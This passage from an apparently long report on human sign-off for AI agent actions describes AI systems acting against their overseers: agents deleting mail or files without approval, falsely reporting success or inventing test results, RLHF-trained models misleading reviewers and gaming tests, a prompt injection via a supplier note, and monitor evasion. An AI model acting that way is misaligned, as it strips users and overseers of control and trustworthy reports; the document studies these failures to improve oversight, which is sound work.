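A mathematician has to approve each manuscript before its release. For the papers with code, they can run the checker and read the statements. For the other 400, they have to follow the argument, find a colleague who can, approve the paper on trust, or refuse it.

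Most actions an agent proposes are more like those 400. Nobody has a formal statement of "harmless" to check them against, and showing that a result is true doesn't show that it is harmless, since a correct proof that a common cipher is breakable could do a great deal of damage. To approve an action safely, the reviewer has to think of every serious way it could go wrong. Forecasts are even harder to review, because the evidence that would settle them doesn't exist yet.

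The database company can move some of its decisions into the easier category by writing a rule and having ordinary software test every proposal against it. For example, the rule could let the agent delete a record only if the customer has no open invoice and has placed no order in the past three years. The employee would then judge only what the rule doesn't settle. A person would still have to decide whether three years is the right limit, because no checker can decide that.

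### What training on approval selects for

Developers often train AI systems on human approval, which changes which harmful actions a reviewer sees. Suppose the database agent proposes 1,000 deletions, 20 of them harmful, and the employee rejects 18 of the 20. When the agent's maker trains it on these verdicts, the agent learns to stop proposing deletions like those 18, but not deletions like the two harmful ones the employee approved.

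In the next batch, the harmful-proposal rate p has fallen from 2% to 0.2%, but the catch rate d has fallen from 90% to zero, because the employee approves the only kind of harmful deletion left. The residual harm rate, p(1−d), is therefore 0.2% in both batches. The agent has improved, but the employee's review no longer prevents any harm. The company might not discover this by planting faults, because the employee will still catch 90% of the planted deletions if they resemble the ones the agent used to propose.

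In this example, training removes only the errors the reviewer notices. If looking right is easier to learn than being right, training also rewards the agent for making more of the errors the reviewer misses.

Chatbots have shown a simple version of this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments. The first model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the chatbot learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which a bias in the human judgments carries over into the trained model's behavior. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites OpenAI's April 2025 rollback of a GPT-4o update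 that had made the model too flattering to be reliable.

### An experiment on misled reviewers, and its flaws

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure how such training affects the people who check the output. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained each model with RLHF or an imitation of it, then had people judge answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

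The reviewers were suited to the job. For the reading task, the team hired 35 experienced readers, who could consult the passage and had three minutes for each question. For the programming task, it hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. Reviewers earned more money for correct judgments.

The training made people approve the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often but barely made the answers more correct. The table shows the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that reviewers did not accept, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

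| Task | Wrong answers approved, before → after training | Catch rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59% → 35% |
| Reading, reward model built from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53% → 30% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70% → 52% |

Reviewers spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests on the programs from after the training, so they hadn't become lazier. In a pilot study, reviewers had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of the benchmark's roughly 34 tests per problem. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the reviewers wrote. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers had to depend on their tests even more. In the reading task, the trained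 model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

The paper's reading task has not held up as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to deceive, though researchers have widely cited the paper for that claim. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the story at all. The model under training therefore had little chance of being right, and the reward model couldn't check its answers, so it could only reward persuasive arguments.

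Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two reading experiments with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model showed no sign of gaming its reward. When they cut the stories again and used the same newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the gaming did not return. They did not repeat the tests with human reviewers or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had truncated about a third of the problems. They also don't dispute that training on approval can reward misleading people. Wen and colleagues argued that the missing story text was realistic because real reviewers often can't check long documents.

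The human error rates are still good measurements of how those reviewers did with those answers. Even before the disputed training, reviewers who could run the code approved three in ten of the wrong programs. The faulty setup also resembles some real ones. If the database agent learned from an employee who never saw the billing records, it would also be rewarded for deletions that look right without those records.

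*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a later experiment that is consistent with the original claim. RLHF raised the share of a model's answers with a top rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, it also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The answers were advice, though, and requests for approval to delete a file or send a payment may give a model less room for rhetoric.

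### Training an agent to stay within what people understand

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to try to stop agents from learning strategies that their overseers can't judge. They name Christiano's approval-directed agent as a forerunner.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation sᵢ learns to choose the action a that maximizes

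r(sᵢ, a) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

Here r is the reward for one step, E is an average over what might happen next, and γ gives later rewards less weight. Because later rewards count, the agent can learn to take an odd-looking step now for a payoff ten steps later, including a payoff that it gets by cheating. MONA removes everything after the first term and puts a human judgment in its place. The agent maximizes

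rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer. It gets no credit for the later payoff of a plan that the overseer doesn't see.

The researchers tested this in three small settings, each of which made it possible to cheat over several steps.

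In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA got a lower score during training but did better on proper tests withheld during training.

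In the second, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points. The model with ordinary training scored higher because it had learned to describe the same finances in a warmer or more doubtful tone depending on nationality. A monitoring model read each summary in full but almost never flagged one, because it was checking for words about nationality and the information was in the tone. The MONA model scored about 0.4 and did not use nationality.

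The third was a grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and then a camera detects the box and ends the game. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, using the original project's published data, that the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training. After MONA, it cheated in none and played as intended in 99.9%.

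### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't address actions that are harmful on their own but look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and give sycophancy as an example. Their formal analysis shows that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive. If the company trained its database agent this way, the agent would have no incentive to make one deletion to help get a later one approved. But it could still learn to propose a single deletion that looks right and isn't, which the employee's sign-off is supposed to catch.

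Because the method depends on the overseer's judgment, the researchers advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They admit that this may severely restrict very capable systems. They also assume that evaluating a plan is easier than producing and carrying it out. This is often true, but it wasn't for Move 37, which an agent trained with MONA would probably never have played. Training with MONA in effect filters out actions the overseer can't follow before any request reaches a reviewer. In 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most cheating.

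In the loan experiment, the cheating returned when approval depended on how each action turned out, even though showing outcomes to the overseer is a natural way to improve its judgment. The researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the summary, and the agent still learned to sneak nationality into the summary. Approval protects against such strategies only when the overseer judges whether an action makes sense in advance, so the overseer needs good foresight.

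In the camera game, the foresight came from a perfect player that the researchers had computed beforehand, and no company has such a player. They found that moderately noisy foresight could also work if the agent could plan a few steps ahead. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a model trained on examples to predict good and bad behavior. The best version never cheated, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath attributes this to the short training, which lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails at the task seldom gets far enough to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of how a well-trained agent would behave under learned approval.

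## What the reviewer is shown and what only the system knows

Even if the database company's employee could recognize every harmful deletion on sight, they could reject only the deletions that the software showed them, and their answer would matter only if the software then did what the screen described. The argument's first premise assumes that the software shows every harmful deletion and does what the screen describes. These assumptions are easy to overlook because a box that waits for an answer seems to guarantee them.

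### Complete mediation

Security engineers call the first requirement complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object. It is one of eight principles for designing protection into computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They picture a wall around each object, with a guard at the door. If the wall has a second, unguarded door, people can bypass even a very good guard.

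The principle also covers times when designers tend to overlook access, such as start-up, maintenance and recovery from a crash. If the database agent can restore an old backup, it can erase customer records added last week without issuing a delete command, so a gate that intercepts only delete commands would not stop it.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advise skepticism toward any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The "always allow" button is such a scheme. An employee who clicks it while the agent is removing exact duplicates has approved deleting exact duplicates, but the software applies that approval to whatever the agent deletes next.

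Another of their principles is to list what the system permits rather than what it forbids. Either list will have gaps, but somebody soon complains when a harmless action is blocked because it isn't on the permitted list, while an action missing from the forbidden list may go through without anyone noticing. A company that asks for approval only when a command matches a list of known dangers may therefore not notice when a dangerous command that isn't on the list runs without approval.

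### An instruction to ask first

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an AI agent called OpenClaw to help with her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent worked well for weeks in a low-stakes test inbox. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox, and it started deleting messages without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, where the agent was running.

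Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue called this a "rookie mistake" and explained that the agent had lost her original instruction. The accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. TechBriefly reports more than 200 emails, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds, and Goldman reports the entire inbox.

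Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the loss to compaction. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text, and compaction condenses the older part of a session when it outgrows that limit. The real inbox held far more text than the test inbox, and the condensed version of the session apparently left out the instruction to wait.

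For those weeks, only a sentence in the agent's context made it wait for Yue's approval, and it already had the access to delete her mail. To her, this looked just like per-action approval, because the agent made suggestions and did nothing until she answered. A company can usually tell whether approval is enforced by checking what the agent's own login permits. If that login is enough to delete a record, the agent can delete it without approval, even if it normally asks first.

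Many products rely on this kind of voluntary compliance. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of their 21 agent products let users write rules for the agent, usually as a file of instructions in ordinary language. The same model interprets the rules and has to obey them, which Wang and colleagues consider no better than asking it to promise to behave. They contrast this with a rule that lets an agent read only one folder, which ordinary software can enforce on every access, however the model interprets it.

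An instruction to ask first is still worth giving, because a model that usually obeys it will do less harm than one that never received it. But the instruction lowers the harmful-proposal rate p, and a company that depends on it is relying on the model's reliability, which sign-off was supposed to replace.

### What 290 damage reports show about prompts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm by the agent, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

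In 56 reports, the agent didn't follow the user's explicit instructions. It ignored an instruction in 38 of these, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its context, as in Yue's case (some reports involve both). A more obedient model would ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that was no longer in its context.

Failures in the software that runs the agent's commands and decides which of them need approval contributed to 218 of the reports, more than the model's own mistakes did. In 52 reports, this software had classified a command by its wording, although different wordings can have the same effect and one wording can have different effects. Some agents also acted outside the channels that their safeguards covered.

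In 31 reports, a person was asked to approve a command but wasn't shown what it would do to their files, which they needed to know to decide. One prompt was for permission to run a project's setup script, which looks routine, but approving it means approving everything inside the script. In another case, a user had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a chain of shell commands that tested whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. One option was to approve and never be asked about that editing command again, which would have given Codex standing permission for a whole class of edits.

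These 31 cases don't show how often prompts mislead people, because people who lose files are more likely to write about it than people whom a prompt saved. In 80 reports, including a few of these 31, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically and so would not have seen a better prompt.

A reviewer can't always find out what a command will do by asking the agent, because agents often don't know either. In 68% of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent announced that no problems had occurred just after erasing a file. In another 11%, the agent gave a false account, such as invented test results. Users did better, with 83% noticing the harm immediately, but only after it had happened.

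### Showing effects instead of commands

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is YoloFS, a layer of software between the agent and the disk. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS puts the change in a holding area and leaves the original alone. At the end, the user sees a list of the files that the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. The agent can't accept its own changes. Discarding changes can't undo the agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS asks the user for permission before the agent opens a sensitive file and shows the file's location.

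Every command the agent runs goes through this layer, so the software catches each file access however the agent words the command. This is complete mediation, but only for files, not for actions such as sending an email or making a payment.

The researchers tried YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In eight, the agent noticed the problem in the list of effects and undid it. In the other three, the agent took the changes for part of the job. A person could still reject them because they were in the holding area, but might make the same mistake. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, and users had fewer questions to answer.

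The database company could do something similar. Most databases can carry out a deletion provisionally and make it permanent later. The company's software could run the agent's deletion this way, list every row that would disappear, and ask an employee to approve the list. Even an employee who had never heard of cascading deletion would then see that removing one duplicate customer also removes 14 invoices.

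### Binding the approval to the effect

Even an accurate prompt protects the company only if the system runs the action the reviewer approved. European rules address the same problem for online payments by tying the payer's confirmation code to the amount and payee shown on the screen. Changing either makes the code invalid.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) apply this idea to agents. They hold that an approval protects an action only if it covers exactly what executes and an agent controlled by an attacker can't produce it.

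In an incident they cite from a two-week security exercise, the first condition wasn't met. An agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset, then double-checked, but both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify who is making a request, and it clearly also requires one to identify who is approving it.

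To test the second condition, Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software packages that developers use to build or run agents. For eight of them, they could measure whether the approved action stayed fixed. It did in three and partly did in a fourth. In the other four, something other than the reviewer could change the action between approval and execution. In five packages, one approval could take effect twice if the agent's run went back to an earlier state. The audit measured the packages' default behavior, and a careful team could close several of these gaps.

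Their own design puts the gate on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. The gate converts the agent's request into a standard description of the effect and shows it on the user's phone. The phone signs the description, and the gate runs the stored version. If the agent later submits different details, nothing runs. The agent may add an explanation, which appears in a box marked as untrusted.

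Fifteen language models acted as AI approvers in a test of how much it matters whether the agent or the gate describes the action. In one case, the user wanted a report sent to their boss, and the agent's request added a second recipient the user had never mentioned. All 15 models approved the request when they read the agent's description, which left out the second recipient, and all 15 refused it when they read the gate's description, which listed both. Across all the attacks, the gate's description raised the share caught from 30% to 98%. It also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

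Review that catches 30% of harmful actions makes up for an agent about 1.4 times as harmful as the alternative, and review that catches 98% makes up for one 50 times as harmful. This difference did not come from any change to the approvers. But the experiment had no human participants, and a tired employee might read the gate's description less closely than a language model does. A second device also showed no measurable benefit over a trustworthy prompt on the agent's own machine.

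### The off-switch game

A reviewer who sees a complete and accurate description of an action may still know less than the agent about whether the action is a good idea, or may know more. Economists and computer scientists study such situations as games, in which each player has some information and some choices.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would want to leave a person in control. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know U. The human does. The robot moves first and has three options, with these payoffs:

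| The robot | If the human refuses | If the human allows |
|---|---|---|
| acts without asking | U | U |
| proposes the action and waits | 0 | U |
| switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and refuses when it is negative. A robot that waits gets U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, for an average of E[max(U, 0)]. Acting without asking averages E[U], and switching off gives 0. Waiting can't do worse than either, because it keeps the gains and removes the losses.

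Suppose 98% of the database agent's deletions are each worth 1 to the company and 2% each cost it 20. Acting alone is worth 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 per deletion. Waiting for an employee who always knows the right answer is worth 0.98. In general, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }.

The first term is the good that the robot would give up by switching off, and the second is the harm it would do by acting alone. Here they are 0.98 and 0.40, so the robot gains 0.40, the smaller of the two, by asking. The gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would do good or harm. It falls to zero as the robot becomes certain.

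This result strongly favors asking, but its conditions are demanding. Asking must not itself reduce the payoff, the human must know what the action is worth, and the robot must have no aim except the human's benefit. The human's answer must also depend on U. An employee who approves everything leaves the company with 0.58, the same as it would get without a reviewer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. The database company's employee is more competent, but the same trade-off applies. If the employee catches a share d of the harmful deletions and wrongly rejects a share w of the harmless ones, asking is worth 0.98(1−w) − 0.40(1−d). With d at 60% and w at 6%, roughly what Yan's participants managed, this comes to 0.76, compared with 0.58 for acting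 alone. If d falls to 10%, asking is worth 0.56, slightly less than acting alone.

An agent that cared only about the company's interests would then have a reason to go around the employee. An agent certain it was right would have a reason to do so whenever it thought the employee might err, and it could be wrong. Present-day agents mostly don't choose their actions by this kind of calculation, so the game doesn't predict what they will do. But it shows that good intentions aren't enough to keep an agent asking for approval, which is a reason to enforce the gate in software.

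### The File Deletion Game

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It keeps a perfectly rational human and an AI that shares the human's goals, but gives each information the other lacks.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The AI obtains code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on 1.0 or modern code that works only on 2.0. Only the AI knows which code it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

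| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. A user on version 1.0 doesn't know which code the request is about, and the average of +3 and −5 is −1, so the user refuses. A user on version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and approves. Each version occurs half the time, so always asking is worth 1 on average.

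Suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth +3 or −1, which averages +1. When the AI has modern code, the user refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, which averages +2.5. The policy averages +1.75 overall, and Garber and colleagues show that the AI and the user can't do better without talking to each other.

The extra 3/4 comes entirely from the top left cell, where the code would have worked but the user, if asked, would have rejected it for fear of a crash. The user would have been perfectly rational to reject it, because the prompt gave too little information. Acting without asking adds no harm in this game, because the failed deletion in the bottom left cell goes ahead under both policies.

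Telling the user in the prompt which code the AI had would be better than letting the AI act alone. The user would then approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, so always asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the most the game allows. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human without any loss. In the File Deletion Game, the AI has only one word to pass on, but an agent that has read four thousand customer emails before proposing a deletion may have more to pass on than anyone can read.

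Conversely, if the AI in these games knows everything the human knows, it loses nothing by never asking. But this assumes that the AI wants what the user wants. A company that uses sign-off because it isn't sure of this would probably rather accept 1 than let the agent decide when to ask.

### Why a better-informed person may get fewer questions

One might expect the AI to ask more often as the user learns more. Garber and colleagues found that it can go the other way. In a second version of the game there are three equally likely systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely types of code:

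| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the user knows only the first digit of the version number. A user who sees a 1 refuses, because the values of the four remaining possibilities average −3/4, while a user who sees a 2 approves. The AI does best by always asking, and the result is worth 1.

Then the user learns the full version number. The code's average value is −2 on version 1.0, so the user still refuses, and +1/2 on version 1.1, so the user now approves. These decisions are sensible for someone who can't see the code, but both are wrong if the AI has code A, which is worth +1 on 1.0 and −2 on 1.1. The AI now does better by running code A without asking, and it asks only about code B. The payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, while the user gets half as many questions.

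The user's new knowledge made their answers more useful for code B and less useful for code A. Giving the human more information never lowers the payoff if both players make the best use of it. It can lower the payoff if the human doesn't consider what the AI's decision to ask implies, and most people answering a permission prompt probably don't. An AI aiming for the best outcome for such a person could have a reason to withhold information from them.

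Partial communication can also backfire. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which allowing the AI one additional message takes it from always asking to almost never asking. So a company can't assume that adding a field to its permission prompt, even an accurate one, strengthens the reviewer's position. These results come from one-step games in which asking carries no penalty and the human is rational. They show that the effect is possible, but nobody has measured how often it occurs.

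### Informed oversight

In both versions of the File Deletion Game, the AI would willingly have shared its information with the user. Christiano, who proposed the approval-directed agent, described a harder case in which the agent has no reason to share its information. He called this the informed oversight problem.

His example was plagiarism. Suppose an overseer wants an AI to write original stories and rewards it for each story that seems good and new. The AI can write one, or it can copy one from an obscure magazine and change the names. The overseer sees a good story either way. To find out whether it is original, they would have to compare it with everything the AI has read, while the AI already knows whether it copied the story.

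A smarter overseer doesn't necessarily solve this. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) formalizes the problem. The overseer gives each output y a reward B(y) as an estimate of its true value U(y). Maximizing the reward amounts to maximizing the true value only if the agent can't predict where the estimate will be wrong. An agent that has thought of something the overseer hasn't may be able to predict this. For example, an agent might work out a complete solution to a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions, then fill in only part of it. The agent knows that its entries can be completed. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will probably reach a different solution, which doesn't show whether the agent's entries can be completed.

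Christiano's problem is about rewards during training, but a reviewer with a permission prompt has the same difficulty. Suppose the database agent reads an email in which a customer explains that they and another customer are different people, then proposes to merge the two customers' records anyway. The prompt shows two records with the same name and address, but not the email. The employee has plenty of time and could recognize the mistake if they saw the email, but would approve the merge without it.

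Refusing every action the reviewer doesn't understand does not clearly solve the problem, because almost any action has some consequences the reviewer can foresee and others they can't. Asking "Would I approve this if it had been my own idea?" may not work either. People's own ideas usually turn out fine even though they can't foresee every consequence, but training on approval may have selected the agent's ideas because their bad consequences are hard to foresee.

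One attempted solution is to show the reviewer the agent's thinking along with its output, so that the reviewer has all the information the agent used. As jessicat points out, the reviewer then has to understand something about how the agent's mind works. An explanation that the agent writes for the reviewer isn't enough, because the agent can leave out the magazine or the email.

Software outside the agent can supply some of the missing information. The database company can log every document the agent opens and show the relevant ones next to the proposal, so that the employee sees the customer's email. A log would help the overseer of the story-writing AI less, because the AI may have read the magazine during training, years before anyone asked it for a story.

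## Harm that no single step reveals

An employee who sees the customer's email next to the merge request has enough information to decide on that request. But some harms result from several decisions together, so a reviewer can judge each one sensibly and still allow the harm.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later it asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent has permission to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the user did ask for a report. If the user approves, the auditor gets the data the user wanted to hold back.

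Asking for approval of the earlier step might not have helped. Copying rows from one of the user's files to another harms nobody as long as the new file stays where it is, so a sensible reviewer could approve that step too. Refusing the final request would still prevent the harm, as with the locally avoidable catastrophes in the Atari games, but nothing in the request shows the reviewer that they should refuse it.

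### Local and cumulative violations

Hossain and colleagues call a violation *local* if it is evident from the proposed action and its arguments, such as the file and the recipient. Sending the invoices to a prohibited recipient would be a local violation. A violation is *cumulative* if a reviewer can recognize it only by relating the proposed action to earlier events or to how a file was created.

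This puts a hard limit on the catch rate. Suppose report.csv sometimes holds totals and sometimes raw rows, and the permission prompt looks the same either way. A reviewer who decides from the prompt alone will reject both kinds equally often, so for these requests the catch rate d equals w, the share of harmless proposals rejected. To catch 90% of the harmful files, the reviewer would have to reject 90% of the harmless ones. More skill or time with the same prompt wouldn't change this.

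Actions can add up to a violation without an attacker. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day in total. It makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each is within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second. A reviewer needs a running total to see the problem, whereas in the invoice case they need to know where the file's contents came from.

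### Showing reviewers the history

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people judge a request better when they can see more of what led up to it. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about harmful requests. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps. Two-thirds of the harmful requests were cumulative violations.

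| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with related steps linked and the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

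In the invoice example, the fourth interface displayed a statement above the buttons that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's restriction. The log already contained all of these facts, so comparing the last two rows of the table shows the effect of arranging the evidence rather than adding to it.

Most of the improvement came from the added evidence. The further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% with the statement may be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the researchers estimated that the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface. The researchers suspect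 that a single statement is too compressed to explain such a chain.

By the earlier formula, review with the fourth interface can offset an agent being about four times as harmful as the alternative, while review with the plain prompt can offset a little under two times. If only 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful, both interfaces would cause about 185 wrong rejections for each harm prevented. The fourth interface would prevent more harm in total, but it takes twice as much of the reviewer's time. Reviewers would probably catch less with either interface if harmful requests were that rare.

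The consequence statements in the study were always correct. A summary can also mislead a careful reviewer even if every sentence in it is true. Kurady and colleagues give the example of an insurance application with five facts that call for closer review, including pending litigation and a large loss still under investigation. Each step summarizes the file for the next, and each summary is faithful to the one before it. The underwriter reads a packet with only one of the five facts and approves the application. Hossain and colleagues reduce this risk by linking each statement to the recorded events behind it, which the reviewer can open.

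### A monitor that keeps the history

An agent under an attacker's influence can't be trusted to write the consequence statement. Hossain and colleagues therefore built a monitor that records what the agent actually does. For each file, the monitor keeps a *lineage*, the set of sources that its contents may come from. When the agent writes a new file z′ using files z₁ to zₖ, the monitor applies the rule

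lineage(z′) ⊇ lineage(z₁) ∪ … ∪ lineage(zₖ).

A new file inherits every source of every input, even if the agent copied nothing from it. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record has gaps, "unknown". It can also block violations and unknowns without asking anyone.

The researchers tested the gate with two small language models. Without the gate, the models caused a forbidden effect in 52 and 58 of 120 runs with planted attacks, compared with 6 and 7 when it was in place. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs with the gate.

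In a separate test of 120 scripted violations, the monitor flagged 107 (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It flagged 95% of the local violations and 86% of the cumulative ones. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless requests. When the researchers removed its accumulated record of earlier steps, it flagged only 20% of the cumulative violations. Without the user's restriction to compare against, it flagged 37.5% and raised three times as many false alarms.

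The monitor did better than the volunteers, although on different cases, and it depends on a complete record. With part of the record missing, it flagged 64% of the cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%. Attacks designed to get past the monitor lowered the share of violations it flagged to 75%. If the monitor also writes the reviewer's consequence statement, the reviewer is likely to miss many of the violations the monitor misses.

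### Approving the plan

A user can instead approve the whole plan before work starts, when they can see all the steps together. If the plan lists three purchases of $90, the $270 total is easy to notice. In the invoice case, the plan might be to collect the invoices, add them up, save the result as report.csv and send it to the auditor. The user would be right to approve it. But the agent reads the planted instructions only after the plan is approved, and it can follow them and still complete every item on the plan.

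A plan can also be wrong because of something it doesn't mention. A software practitioner interviewed for *Waypoint* described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Five of the ten practitioners had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the result or could undo it.

Agents also often depart from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write a plan and then work through the task step by step, with nothing forcing them to follow the plan. A run counted as faithful if the agent carried out all the checkable steps in order, even if it took other actions in between. On three of four benchmarks, fewer than half of the runs were faithful, and for plans of more than ten steps, at most about 11% were. Most of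 these departures were probably harmless. However, even a faithful run could do the harm, because copying raw rows into report.csv could be one of the extra actions.

Users notice such departures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 6,623 reports in Reddit posts of agents failing their users. Of these, 11.5% described an agent departing from the expected or agreed course. One user complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." People post about what annoys them, so the percentage doesn't measure how often agents do this. The broader group of complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% of the total to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026.

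Reminding an agent of its plan helps somewhat. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 21,120 runs by coding agents given a standard bug-fixing plan, an altered version or no plan. Repeating the standard plan every five steps, instead of giving it only once, helped all four models fix more bugs but improved compliance for only one. Software can also force an agent to follow the plan's structure, which raised success on simulated household tasks from 48% to 92% in a study by Oota and colleagues.

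But strictly enforcing a bad plan can keep an agent from finishing its task. Some of Liu and colleagues' agents got stuck on bugs that they fixed when they had no plan, because the plan called for a test they couldn't write correctly. Enforcing the order of the steps also doesn't control what the agent puts in the file.

### Limits on totals

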